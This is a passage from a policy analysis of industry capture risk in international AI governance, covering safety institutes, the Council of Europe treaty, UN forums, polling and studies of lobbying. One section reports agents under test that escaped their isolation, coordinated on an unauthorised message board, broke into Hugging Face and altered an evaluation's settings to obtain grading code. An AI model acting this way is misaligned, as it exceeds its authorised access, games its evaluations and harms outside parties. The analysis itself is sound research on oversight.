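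On 1 December 2026 the AI Security Institute reported that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had broken into its hardest simulated company network in every completed run, with no human help and their safeguards off. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had failed every time (*GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, 2026). This is valuable evidence for anyone deciding how to regulate such models. It is weaker evidence that the institute is independent, because a company may not mind a government confirming that its product is powerful. The findings about weak safeguards and disobedient agents are stronger evidence of the institute's independence.

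The institutes can test some models without anyone's permission, because developers such as Meta and Moonshot, which makes Kimi, have released models that anyone can download and run. In July 2026 the UK institute reported that two other downloadable Chinese models matched the hacking performance of closed models released four to seven months earlier. A company cannot easily stop such a test or delay publication of the results.

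### Permission, partnerships and shared staff

An institute can test a leading closed model after its release, as any customer can, but it usually needs the developer's help to get access to an unreleased model or one with its safeguards removed. The December result depended on such access. The UK institute describes its work with Anthropic and OpenAI as voluntary, and it has signed or announced partnerships with Google DeepMind and Microsoft.

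The American institute depends on similar agreements. Those with OpenAI and Anthropic date from August 2024, and MeriTalk reported that the institute later renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. In May 2026 it added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. Developers often supplied versions with weaker safeguards or none.

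An institute that needs access to a developer's next model has the same reason to soften a criticism as a minister hoping for early access. It may also wait to report a fault until the developer has fixed it, which is often right because publishing an unfixed weakness helps attackers. An outsider would find it hard to tell a responsible delay from a convenient one. *Signals in the Noise* cites earlier research that warned of this risk of capture and added that close ties with companies weaken the appetite for tougher enforcement.

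Voluntary access can also be unfair to the companies that grant it. The December report covered only OpenAI's models, and the institute expected to test other developers' models later. Until it does, readers can't tell whether a rival's model would perform as well. A firm that cooperates early may get worse press than one that doesn't, which gives every firm a reason to hesitate to grant access.

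The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse (IAIEC)* (2026) argues that claims about AI safety still rest entirely on tests by developers or by assessors they choose. The UK institute's published work makes "entirely" hard to accept, but the Federation is right that developers still control much of the evidence, especially before a release.

Some of the institutes' staff come from the firms they test. In February 2024 the UK institute reported that it had recruited leaders from DeepMind as well as from Oxford. The institutes would struggle to build competent teams without such recruits, because few people outside the leading companies have trained or tested very large models. Pagliari's evidence on the revolving door in finance is mixed, which is a reason not to assume that these recruits are lenient, and their experience in the firms may help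 them find faults.

Intellectual capture would be subtler, since former company researchers might take their old employers' view of which risks matter. The July guide offers only slight evidence either way. The testing software it recommends comes from the UK institute and from Singapore, so the members have not simply adopted the companies' tools. They also advise evaluators to check that early results broadly agree with the developer's scores or other published ones, and to investigate large differences. This is a sensible way to discover that a model is running badly, but an evaluator who kept adjusting a test until the result matched the company's figure would also reproduce any exaggeration in that figure.

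### The network's exposure at the end of 2026

The network's exposure to capture through access is high. Companies and researchers helped identify the open questions in San Diego, but no outside group has a regular place in the network, and only the accounts of the San Francisco and Seoul meetings mention civil society. Public comment on the NIST draft does not change this rating, for the same reason that the Basel consultations did not. The rating would fall to medium if the campaigners who came to Seoul helped draft the advice on agents.

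Oversight rates medium because the network publishes its conclusions and disagreements, and national parliaments can question their own institutes. The American institute alone would rate worse after the reports of November 2026.

Few people outside the field follow the network's methods, so low salience leaves it highly exposed to capture. TIME covered the launch, but the change of name was reported in *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without ‘safety’* by MLex, a subscription service for specialists in regulation. Individual institutes get more attention. The technology site The Next Web covered the December result in Constantin (2026), *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours*, and news of the American institute's ties to the White House reached general audiences. Readers of those stories learned what a model could do or who was in charge,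 but probably nothing about the advice that experts from ten governments had been writing on how to test models.

The network rates medium on outside information, though it does better than the OECD or the G7's monitoring scheme. Its members have independent evidence about models that anyone can download and products already on sale. But they need a developer's cooperation for the most important pre-release tests, and the public benefits only when an institute publishes its findings.

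## Two forums with wider membership: the Council of Europe and the United Nations

Two organisations with many more members than the network of AI safety institutes have also worked on AI, and both invited campaigners and companies to take part. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 countries that is separate from the European Union, negotiated a binding treaty but excluded outsiders from the drafting. The United Nations, which has 193 member states, set up a scientific panel and an annual conference. It has kept the conference open to outsiders but has not yet negotiated a text there.

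### How observers lost their place in the drafting

The Council of Europe's work on an AI treaty began openly. In 2020 and 2021 a committee of experts worked out what the treaty might contain. Digital Watch's *Convention on AI and human rights (CoE process)* lists among the committee's observers Human Rights Watch, the digital-rights group Access Now and the International Chamber of Commerce (ICC), a business association. Verfassungsblog's *The Council of Europe Creates a Black Box for AI Policy* reports that civil society observers attended every meeting for two years, made suggestions and worked with national delegations. They did not get everything they wanted, but they thought they had made substantial progress.

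A new Committee on Artificial Intelligence then took over to write the treaty. Besides the 46 member states and the EU, it included 11 other countries, among them the United States, Canada and Japan. In September 2022 the United States proposed a drafting group limited to potential parties to the treaty, meaning governments and the EU. ICC (2023) reported that Canada and the United Kingdom spoke in support and that the committee did not formally approve it by consensus. The drafting moved into private meetings anyway. Statewatch's *Council of Europe convention on artificial intelligence* quotes a press report that the Americans wanted "to avoid countries' positions becoming public".

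Business observers also lost access to the drafting. Meta, Microsoft and campaign groups such as AlgorithmWatch attended the full committee's next meeting, but none had a right to join the drafting group. A large American company could still take its views to officials in Washington, whose colleagues were doing the drafting. Campaigners could lobby their governments too, though usually with less money and fewer contacts. There is no evidence that companies asked for the closed group.

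In response, Statewatch, which monitors civil liberties in Europe, published an early draft along with comments from governments, companies and campaigners. On 4 July 2023, organisations that took part in the wider committee wrote to its chair. ECNL's *Council of Europe must not water down their human rights standards* reports that they "deeply regret" their exclusion and fear a weak treaty. Campaigners also took their case to the Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly, made up of members of national parliaments. According to CAIDP's *Council of Europe Finalizes Draft AI Treaty*, the Assembly listened to them, and CAIDP urged ministers to adopt the Assembly's recommendations before approving the text.

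Ministers adopted the treaty in May 2024. CAIDP's *Council of Europe adopts first international treaty on artificial intelligence* (2024) reproduces an official account in which companies, campaigners and academics took part as observers. Irish Tech News quoted the Council of Europe's secretary general praising the drafting's "open and inclusive approach". That description fits the preparatory work, but the drafting itself was much less open.

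### What the treaty asks of private companies

The main dispute was over whether the treaty should cover private companies. Euractiv's *EU's AI ambitions at risk* (June 2023) described an American-led push to exclude them and warned that this could make the treaty worthless.

The final text of the Council of Europe (2024) treaty is a compromise. Governments must apply its principles to public bodies and to companies that act for them. They must also address the risks from other companies' use of AI, but each government can choose whether to apply the treaty's principles and obligations to those companies or take "other appropriate measures".

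When a city uses software to rank applicants for public housing, the treaty's obligations apply even if a contractor runs it. If a private landlord uses the same software, a government that chose "other measures" might only publish guidance for landlords and argue that this served the treaty's purpose.

By late October 2026, three parties had declared how they would address the private sector, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*. Norway will apply the treaty's principles to private companies, and Ukraine will take other measures. The EU will apply the principles through its AI Act, which already regulates companies, so the treaty may change little for firms there.

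By then the EU and 20 states, including the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Japan, had signed the treaty. Only the EU had ratified it, in May 2026. The treaty needs five ratifications to take effect, at least three of them from Council of Europe members (Wahl, *Anniversary of CoE's AI Convention*), so it was still not in force two years after the first signatures.

### Did the protest win concessions?

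Mattli and Woods's framework predicts protest and partial concessions when people with strong demands face a closed forum. The treaty seems to fit, because campaigners protested and companies ended up partly covered.

But the protest may not have caused the compromise. Euractiv wrote that the treaty could become a benchmark for the EU's own AI rules. That possibility gave the EU a reason to want companies covered. The EU was also in the drafting group, so a bargain between it and the United States could have produced much the same clause even without the campaigners' letter. Drezner expects rival standards when the great powers disagree, and a treaty that lets each side keep its own method comes close to that.

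The campaigners' late appeal is a better test of their influence. The flexible treatment of companies was already in the draft when the campaigners turned to the Parliamentary Assembly, and it remained when ministers adopted the treaty. On this point, at least, their late objection failed, as Lall would expect.

Companies had an obvious interest in a narrow treaty, but the evidence about the drafting shows only what the American government wanted, not whether companies shaped its position.

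### How the UN chooses its scientists

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. They write an annual report on what existing research shows about AI's opportunities, risks and effects. They do not recommend policies, and military AI is outside their remit.

The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) sets out how the UN selects the Panel's members. The secretary-general issues an open call and recommends 40 people, and the General Assembly appoints them. No more than two may share a nationality or an employer, and UN staff are not eligible. According to the United Nations' *FAQ* on the Panel, more than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied. In *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members*, Guterres says two UN agencies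 and the UN's digital technologies office reviewed the candidates.

Candidates must disclose any financial, professional or personal interest that could affect their impartiality, and members must keep their disclosures up to date. One negotiating draft, the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning* (2025), only encouraged disclosure, and the next required it. Members also promise not to take instructions from any government or other source, according to the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026). But the resolution does not bar company employees from the Panel or specify when a member with a conflict must stay out of a discussion.

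Oweke, in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, counts four Panel members who work mainly for big American technology firms. The United Nations' *Panel Members* page lists them at Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Salesforce. Most of the other members hold university posts. Oweke, who negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, recalls that governments argued over how much influence they should have on the Panel but widely agreed on protecting it from big technology firms. They could not agree on detailed working rules, so they left the Panel to write its own.

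Outsiders cannot yet check how well the disclosure rule works. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report*, found no published declarations of members' interests. The Panel named its donors (Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund) but did not say how much each gave. The European Medicines Agency publishes its experts' declarations in a searchable database. The UN's climate panel keeps its declarations confidential, but a standing committee reviews them. Tucker and colleagues say these gaps are not evidence of capture. Dignum served on the UN advisory body that recommended creating the Panel, so she is unlikely to be hostile to the idea.

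Their more serious criticism is that the Panel's claims about what AI can do rely heavily on figures from developers and people close to them. The Panel does this despite warning that developers carry out many of the safety assessments of their own systems and that institutions for independent assessment "remain embryonic". Berman calls this problem information capture, and replacing the four company employees with professors would not solve it.

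### Two days in Geneva

The Panel presents its report to the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which meets for up to two days a year. The president of the General Assembly appoints two co-chairs, one from a developed country and one from a developing country. Governments do not negotiate at the Dialogue. The co-chairs write a summary in their own name, and no government has to accept it.

The Dialogue's first full session took place on 6 and 7 July 2026, with Estonia and El Salvador as co-chairs. According to the United Nations' *FAQ*, more than 3,000 people attended, including delegations from 163 countries and representatives of over 1,000 other organisations. The UN had received 1,532 written submissions beforehand and used them to help set the agenda. A government and an outside organisation jointly chaired each of the four themes: AI's opportunities, unequal access, safety and human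 rights. A civil society network also gave a keynote speech in the session for senior government figures. *APC's keynote address at the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Chima, 2026) reproduces the speech.

The results were modest. The co-chairs' summary found growing agreement that poorer countries need more skills and computing power, and that AI must respect human rights and protect children. The secretary-general announced a pledge on child safety and a network to help countries build expertise in AI. A UN website collected more than 350 commitments, announcements and initiatives, all of them voluntary.

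### Who made use of the open door

An open forum can still suffer de facto capture if hardly anyone outside the industry takes part. The written submissions suggest that this did not happen. *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Aneja and Gupta, 2026) reports that civil society sent the largest share and that more than half of the submissions came from Asia and Africa. Banks, by contrast, dominated the consultations on capital rules.

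However, sending a document is much cheaper than going to Geneva. The United Nations also required a nomination letter from an organisation, so private citizens could not register on their own. Four donors (three foundations and the Slovak foreign ministry) helped participants from developing countries attend. The UN's published totals do not separate companies from campaign groups, so they don't show whether those who could afford the trip dominated the meeting. The next day, civil society groups, academics and UN staff organised a meeting attended by 70 people from civil society and 17 from industry, according to the Global Network Initiative's *Report Launch*. Much of that balance is probably due to who organised the meeting. Few groups attended the World Trade Organization's conferences repeatedly, and it will take several more Dialogues to know whether the UN can do better.

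It is also unclear how much the submissions mattered. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026), in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, report that governments were the only group to rank help with building AI capacity first, while most other groups put safety first. EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), by three legal scholars, concludes that access to AI was the one recurring theme on which governments might make commitments. The Global Network Initiative's *Reflections on the Inaugural UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) records calls for the UN to show how it uses outsiders' contributions.

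Wider access to AI would also bring more customers to the companies that sell it. Aneja and Gupta complain that the emphasis on access obscures who profits. Companies needn't have chosen the theme, since governments with few data centres and little expertise have good reasons of their own to want wider access. But the industry has little reason to resist this theme, which is also the easiest one for governments to agree on.

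Company leaders also have a more exclusive route into the UN system. In July 2026 the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, helped launch the AI for Good Global Commission. Tanner and colleagues describe a body of about 44 members, where heads of state and UN officials sit with executives from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia. They mention no trade unionists or campaigners. The commission says its priority is the 2.2 billion people still offline. It has no power to make rules, but its members include people whom most of the organisations at the Dialogue would struggle to meet.

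### Are universal forums harder to capture?

One argument for universal forums is that a company seeking influence must persuade more governments. The G7 has seven member governments, several of which host leading developers, while the UN has 193, most with no major AI company to protect. The Panel found that American and Chinese companies develop almost all leading general-purpose models.

The vote on the Panel's members is some evidence for this view. The United States objected to the appointments in February 2026 and called the Panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach" of the UN's mandate. UNRIC's *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel* (2026) reports that the Assembly approved the list by 117 votes to 2, with only Paraguay joining the United States. In the Council of Europe, the United States had obtained its closed drafting group without formal approval, perhaps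 because other governments wanted it to sign the treaty.

The UN may avoid capture by companies mainly because it cannot make them do anything. Aneja and Gupta point out that the Dialogue lacks the legal authority to turn discussion into enforceable commitments. The Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) argues that universal membership gives the UN its legitimacy but also makes it hard to agree on more than the lowest common denominator. A firm that wants no new rules may not need to lobby such a forum, because slow talks give it the same result.

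Universal forums are also open to distortions that have little to do with companies. In Geneva, the EU, Australia and Uruguay wanted AI governance to rest on human rights law. According to EJIL: Talk!, the joint statement of the Group of 77 and China, which speaks for developing countries, did not mention human rights, dignity or freedom. A government that uses AI to watch its own citizens has a motive to weaken rules on surveillance, whatever the industry thinks. The four conditions do not cover this motive because they concern only exposure to an industry. Scientific appointments can become political too. Ukraine abstained in the February vote because the Russian nominee had close links with state institutions, including a large state-owned bank.

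The sceptic's argument is stronger for now, but the Dialogue has met in full only once. Its next session, in New York in May 2027, will be harder. The new co-chairs, from Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea, must hold talks between governments to agree on "common understandings" about priorities for governing AI. The General Assembly told them to take other groups' contributions into account but did not give those groups a seat in the talks. The Council of Europe excluded outside groups at the same stage.

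### How exposed the two forums are

| Condition | Council of Europe, drafting, 2022–2024 | UN Dialogue, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Access | High | Low |
| Oversight | Medium | Medium |
| Salience | Medium | Medium |
| Outside information | Medium | Medium |

On access, the Council of Europe's preparatory work would have rated low for capture risk, like the OECD's in 2019, because campaigners and business had the same standing before drafting began. The rating rose to high when a closed group took over the drafting, although observers kept their seats in the full committee. The UN's rating is low because outside groups helped shape the agenda and chair the discussions. It would rise to medium or high in 2027 if governments negotiate the common understandings alone.

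Both forums have a medium level of oversight. The Council of Europe kept negotiating positions private, but its Parliamentary Assembly examined the draft. States also have to ratify the treaty, which gives many national parliaments a say. The UN publishes submissions and transcripts of the Dialogue, but outsiders cannot review how the co-chairs wrote their summary.

The treaty had medium salience because campaigners followed it closely and the press sometimes reported on it. The Dialogue's salience was probably medium too. Six heads of state or government attended, but there was no rule for the public to pay attention to.

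Outsiders had independent evidence on some of the harms that the treaty addresses. According to CAIDP, civil society groups told the drafting committee that they had worked to document problems with systems that decide who gets a job, a public benefit or a prison sentence. The groups knew much less about how companies build and test those systems. The UN's scientists collect the available research in one public report, but they can't inspect a model that its developer keeps private.

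## Public alarm about AI in 2025 and 2026, and whether it reached the forums

Tanker safety improved after accidents that were obvious to people living on the coast. The AI industry had an accident in July 2026, when agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Most Americans already wanted stricter rules for the industry. Mattli and Woods argue that such a failure leads to effective pressure only if people learn what happened, someone organises them, and they can agree on a remedy.

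### Widespread concern, low priority

In June 2026, 52% of American adults were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, and only 9% were more excited than concerned, according to Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026). The share who were more concerned rose from 37% in 2021 to 52% in 2023 and has hardly moved since, so overall concern was already high before 2025. The recent growth is among adults under 30, from 42% in 2023 to 55% in 2026. In the same survey, 71% of adults expected AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next twenty years, up from 64% in 2024.

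Support for regulation is even broader. In July, Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) found 89% support for independent review of the most powerful systems before release. People can favour a safety rule in a survey without giving anything up, but in a September Quinnipiac University poll, 86% supported independent safety standards even if these slowed development, as EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026) reports.

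How important people say AI is depends on how pollsters ask. In an October AP-NORC survey, also reported by EconoTimes, people could choose as many issues as they liked, and 35% counted AI among the most important for their vote in the November 2026 congressional elections, compared with 85% for the economy and 64% for the war with Iran. Daniller, Cerda and colleagues (2026), in *As the 2026 Midterms Approach, Economy Is Front and Center*, instead asked voters in July to name, in their own words, the one issue they most wanted candidates to discuss. In that survey, 29% named an economic subject and fewer than 4% named AI.

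In March, Blue Rose Research's *Research on AI Data Centers, Costs, & Pollution* (2026) ranked AI 30th of 40 issues but found it rising faster than any other. In PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026), about four in ten voters on election day named the economy as the top issue and three in ten named the state of democracy, leaving roughly three in ten for everything else.

For Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026), senior congressional staffers picked the three issues they thought would matter most to voters. Only 6% included AI or data centres, while 93% included inflation and the cost of living. If Culpepper is right that business loses power when politicians fear the voters, AI companies have more reason to be reassured by these figures than worried by the polls on regulation.

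For now, voters also have no obvious way to reward or punish a party over AI, and a vote for either party doesn't clearly show their views on it. Daniller and colleagues found that 51% of adults agreed with neither party on AI policy, by far the largest such share among the twelve subjects they asked about. An ambitious politician might see an opportunity in this.

### Data centres and distant committees

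Data centres have angered voters more than any other part of AI. Opposition to local data centres rose by 12 points between March and summer 2026, while views on regulating AI barely changed, according to the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to local data centers rises sharply*. By September, 72% opposed a data centre in their community. Exit polls in November again found large majorities against data centres, as CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports. Tamilla Triantoro, a business professor at Quinnipiac, said that public acceptance of AI is tested when it takes physical form in a particular place.

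Opponents of a data centre can go to a council meeting and ask the council to refuse the permit. They are the angriest and best-organised part of the public alarm about AI, but they have little reason to approach the international forums, none of which decides where data centres go. *Proceed with Caution* (Whittaker, 2026) found that voters worry most about immediate risks to themselves and their families. A guide to measuring what an AI model can do affects those risks only indirectly, through laws and company practices that may come years later.

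Gallup's *Reward, Risk, and Regulation*, a survey with the research group SCSP, found that majorities of Americans favour multilateral cooperation in developing AI. But people can approve of cooperation without knowing who is doing it. Even many people who work on AI don't know the G7's reporting framework in detail, and ordinary voters very probably know less.

Data on press coverage show more clearly whom journalists quote than which forums they follow. For *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues searched Google News for articles on AI policy around three AI summits and got 24,629 results. Their search terms named the United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom, so the total combines coverage of the summits and of national laws and doesn't show how much attention any forum received.

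They also cite an earlier analysis of 1,000 articles on AI, in which companies were by far the most quoted and none of the 25 most-quoted people or organisations came from civil society. In another analysis, of the New York Times, 67% of the quotations came from technology companies and 6% from civil society. Heavy coverage of AI can therefore give readers mostly the industry's account, much as Culpepper found with company takeovers.

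### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of its agents, which were supposed to be isolated during the test. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, published its findings in August in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). About 1,200 agents had communicated on an unauthorised message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Their main motive seemed to be learning how the test was scored, rather than stealing the answers.

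In a disclosure quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter *AI #195* (2026), OpenAI also reported that on 19 July five agents built on other agents' work to run commands on its research machines, change an evaluation's settings and retrieve private grading code. OpenAI called the break-in at Hugging Face a "warning shot".

The three organisations had access to different evidence. Hugging Face could examine its own systems without asking anyone, but traces on a victim's computers would not show how many agents had used a message board elsewhere or what they were trying to achieve. That evidence was in OpenAI's records, so METR must have depended on OpenAI's cooperation for its most important findings. METR's judgement could still be independent, but another developer might refuse it access.

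The incident on OpenAI's own machines had no outside victim who could have reported it, so the public depended on OpenAI's willingness to disclose it. By contrast, oil from the *Torrey Canyon* reached beaches in two countries whether or not the ship's owners disclosed the spill. When an AI system misbehaves inside a laboratory, outsiders may see nothing, and the institutes' own tests fill only part of this gap.

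It is hard to tell whether the break-in made the public more worried, because Pew's June survey, which came before it, and the AP-NORC survey, which came after it, used different questions. Many of the 35% who counted AI among the most important issues in October may never have heard of Hugging Face.

### Courts, agencies and legislatures

OpenAI responded first. On 18 August it announced a two-week pause in some of its training, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules* (2026). A company's own pause resembles the voluntary scheme that tanker owners set up after the *Torrey Canyon* oil spill. It may do real good, but the company decides how long it lasts and what happens next.

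California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (*California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, Los Angeles Times, 2026). The suit could produce information as well as a penalty, because a court can order a company to hand over documents, whereas METR had to rely on cooperation. If the case settles early, much of that evidence may never become public.

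The US Federal Trade Commission, which protects consumers, can also demand records. In October it confirmed that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic, reportedly for documents on safety incidents, among other things (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 2026). The inquiry began that summer, but it concerns whether the two companies violated consumer protection law, so it would be wrong to treat it simply as a response to the break-in.

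Some legislative activity predated the break-in. A House committee advanced a bill on the American testing institute in June. In July a large survey of political battlegrounds found overwhelming support for a new federal AI agency and a government-designed safety test. The Washington Examiner's *Artificial intelligence agency and safety rules have overwhelming support, poll shows* predicted that the results would put lawmakers under growing pressure to support legislation.

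Meanwhile, an amendment to the European Union's AI Act took effect on 27 July and postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, as the National Law Review reports in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Birhane and colleagues blame the European Commission for uncritically adopting industry's call to "simplify" the law. Governments may also have wanted more time to prepare, and they had negotiated the amendment before the break-in. But the amendment also banned apps that create fake nude images of people. It thus set a strict new rule against an abuse that anyone can understand while delaying more technical duties, a pattern familiar from bank regulation after 2008.

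### Why the forums' response may come late

METR published its findings in August, too late for the G7 leaders' meeting at Evian in June or the UN's Global Dialogue on 6 and 7 July. The first scheduled talks at which governments might act on them are the UN negotiations in New York in May 2027. The OECD's next report on its AI principles is not due until 2029.

Of the forums, the network of AI safety institutes does the work closest to the problem. Its plan to cover AI agents next fits the lessons of the break-in, but the break-in may not have prompted it, since laboratories had been moving towards agents for some time. Better evidence of a response would be specific advice on how to isolate agents from the internet and from one another during testing, or a request by the members to see a developer's incident records. The new version of the G7's questionnaire also covers agents, but the G7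 released it in May, two months before the break-in.

The IMO could meet within two months of the *Torrey Canyon* wreck because it was a standing body with authority over ship safety. Neither the G7 nor the UN Dialogue is set up to react that quickly, and public attention may fade before they next meet.

Governments also have a commercial reason to hesitate. In *AI regulation*, Lancieri (2025) argues that governments compete to lead in AI and that companies exploit this competition strategically, sometimes by trying to capture the rules. Fear that companies will take advantage of differences between national rules may push governments towards common ones, probably within clubs of countries with similar interests. But he also expects governments to resist harmonisation because the stakes are so high. A government may therefore protect a company abroad even when it is angry with that company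 at home.

### Who is organising, and what they propose

The campaign for stricter AI rules has entrepreneurs, in Mattli and Woods's terms. Public Citizen (2026), an American consumer group, collected dozens of polls in April to warn that any lawmaker aligned with the industry is "on the wrong side of public opinion". A coalition of labour, consumer, environmental and other groups launched a "People's AI Action Plan" in opposition to the White House's plan, which it said technology companies had written. State governments can contribute their own expertise and money, as California has done by suing.

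The opponents have more money than most of these groups. Birhane and colleagues describe a new super PAC, a political fund that can spend without limit on elections, whose founders include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. The fund has pledged tens of millions of dollars to promote industry-friendly policies. Meta has paid for a multimillion-dollar advertising campaign that presents data centres as good for farming towns. This money targets American voters and politicians, but it could also affect the forums through the officials those politicians appoint.

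Rival firms are less predictable, because a small firm may oppose larger ones on one rule and side with them on another. Hugging Face was the victim of the break-in, which gives it a reason to want developers to contain their agents better. But it also depends on people sharing models freely, so it might lose from rules that restrict releases. Wei, Ezell and colleagues, in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, cite a 2023 statement by Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, among industry warnings about capture that seem self-serving. They also report that the French start-up Mistral lobbied for an exemption from the EU's AI Act.

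Insurers could in principle do for AI what they did for shipping, by charging more to developers that isolate their agents badly. They would have to make inspection a condition of cover to find out which developers those are.

Mandatory testing by someone other than the developer is the idea with the best chance of uniting supporters of stricter rules. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* reports that voters preferred required review to voluntary review by 65% to 22%, and government-led standards to company-led standards by 62% to 24%. The institute campaigns for such rules and chose how to describe the options, which may have affected the exact margins. But the direction agrees with Verasight's poll, in which 43% thought industry-drafted rules would mainly benefit the companies and only 9% thought they would mainly protect the public.

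The agreement is weaker on data centres. In the AI Policy Institute's poll, voters preferred data centres with safeguards to a complete ban by only 47% to 38%. If a company offers a town cheaper electricity and less noise, and the protesters accept, they gain something valuable, but fewer people are left to press for independent testing.

The case against new rules is simpler to state. Opponents argue that regulation slows innovation and lets China get ahead. This argument can persuade officials from competing countries without any lobbying, and it is harder to answer in an international forum when China is absent.

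### What three studies of industry influence measured

Wei and colleagues held 17 interviews with experts on AI policy in January and February 2024, a few months after the G7 adopted its code. Most were with people in the United States, and the researchers excluded anyone then working for a developer of general-purpose AI. They read out definitions, showed each interviewee a table of ways in which an industry can influence policy, and asked which ones mattered.

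Most interviewees did not think American policy was captured at the time, though many were concerned about how much influence the industry had. Agenda-setting came up in 15 interviews, direct advocacy in 13 and influence through academia in 10. Most worried about weak rules or none, and only three discussed companies using regulation against competitors. Some thought that voluntary promises, including those made to the White House in 2023, set the agenda for later regulation. This plausibly describes what happened with the G7 code.

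The interviews help identify the routes companies use, but they record opinions. The table may have prompted some answers, and 17 interviews from early 2024 are a poor guide to American policy in late 2026. The experts also named 14 different goals for regulation, and this disagreement about the public interest would make Carpenter and Moss's test of capture hard to apply.

In June 2026, Birhane and colleagues published a count of reports of industry influence. They listed 27 "mechanisms of capture" and looked for them in 100 news articles. Researchers had collected 25 of the articles themselves, and the other 75 came from Reuters' coverage around the summits in Britain, South Korea and France. Birhane's team found 249 instances of the mechanisms, and only 11 articles had none. The claim that regulation stifles innovation appeared in 16% of the articles, and complaints about red tape appeared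 in 15%.

The count of 249 includes lobbying and officials' moves into industry, but also exaggerating what AI can do and sponsoring events, which may have no effect on any rule, so it should not be read as 249 cases of capture. Two researchers coded each article separately. At first they chose exactly the same mechanisms for only 21 of the 100 articles and had none in common for 35. They then discussed their differences and dropped labels they could not agree on. The choice of articles also affected the results, since lobbying appeared in 40% of the articles the researchers had collected and in 3% of the Reuters articles.

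Birhane and colleagues state that they do not measure how much capture occurs. Their Reuters sample comes closer to an international forum than anything else in the three studies, because it covers the weeks around the summits. But they did not check whether what companies said or did then changed anything that governments agreed at the summits.

The newest study, *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, November 2026), examines one formal channel, the request for comment. It covers 40 requests on AI from American federal agencies, which drew 13,698 comments. After removing very short comments, duplicates and some other files, the researchers analysed 2,664 and used a language model to extract the sources each one cited.

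Companies' comments cited fewer sources than those of any other kind of organisation, which is not what we would expect if companies were overwhelming regulators with technical evidence. A business comment of typical length cited about four sources, while a university or civil society comment of the same length cited more than nine. Businesses relied mainly on websites. All kinds of organisation commonly cited their own work, but 38 organisations, including companies, universities and campaign groups, accounted for 55% of these self-citations.

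Tran and colleagues conclude that there is little sign of information capture through public comments alone. That is a fair reading of what they counted, but the dependence that worries Berman could exist without any citations. The facts regulators most need, such as how a model behaved before its release, are often unpublished, so a company can share them with an official at a meeting or withhold them. Tran and colleagues also could not test whether any comment changed a rule, partly because many of the requests have not led to one. They removed comments that were too short, which came mostly from individuals, so the study is a better guide to organisations than to the general public.

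Their subject is American, but comments to NIST may also have influenced the July guide from the network of AI safety institutes. To find out, somebody would have to compare NIST's draft, the comments on it and the network's final text.

Commain made that kind of comparison for Basel III, but none of the three AI studies does so for an international forum. The UN has published the written submissions to its Dialogue, so researchers could compare them with the co-chairs' summary and, after May 2027, with whatever governments agree on in New York. They could not yet do the same for the network's San Diego meeting, because the official accounts do not record what companies asked for.
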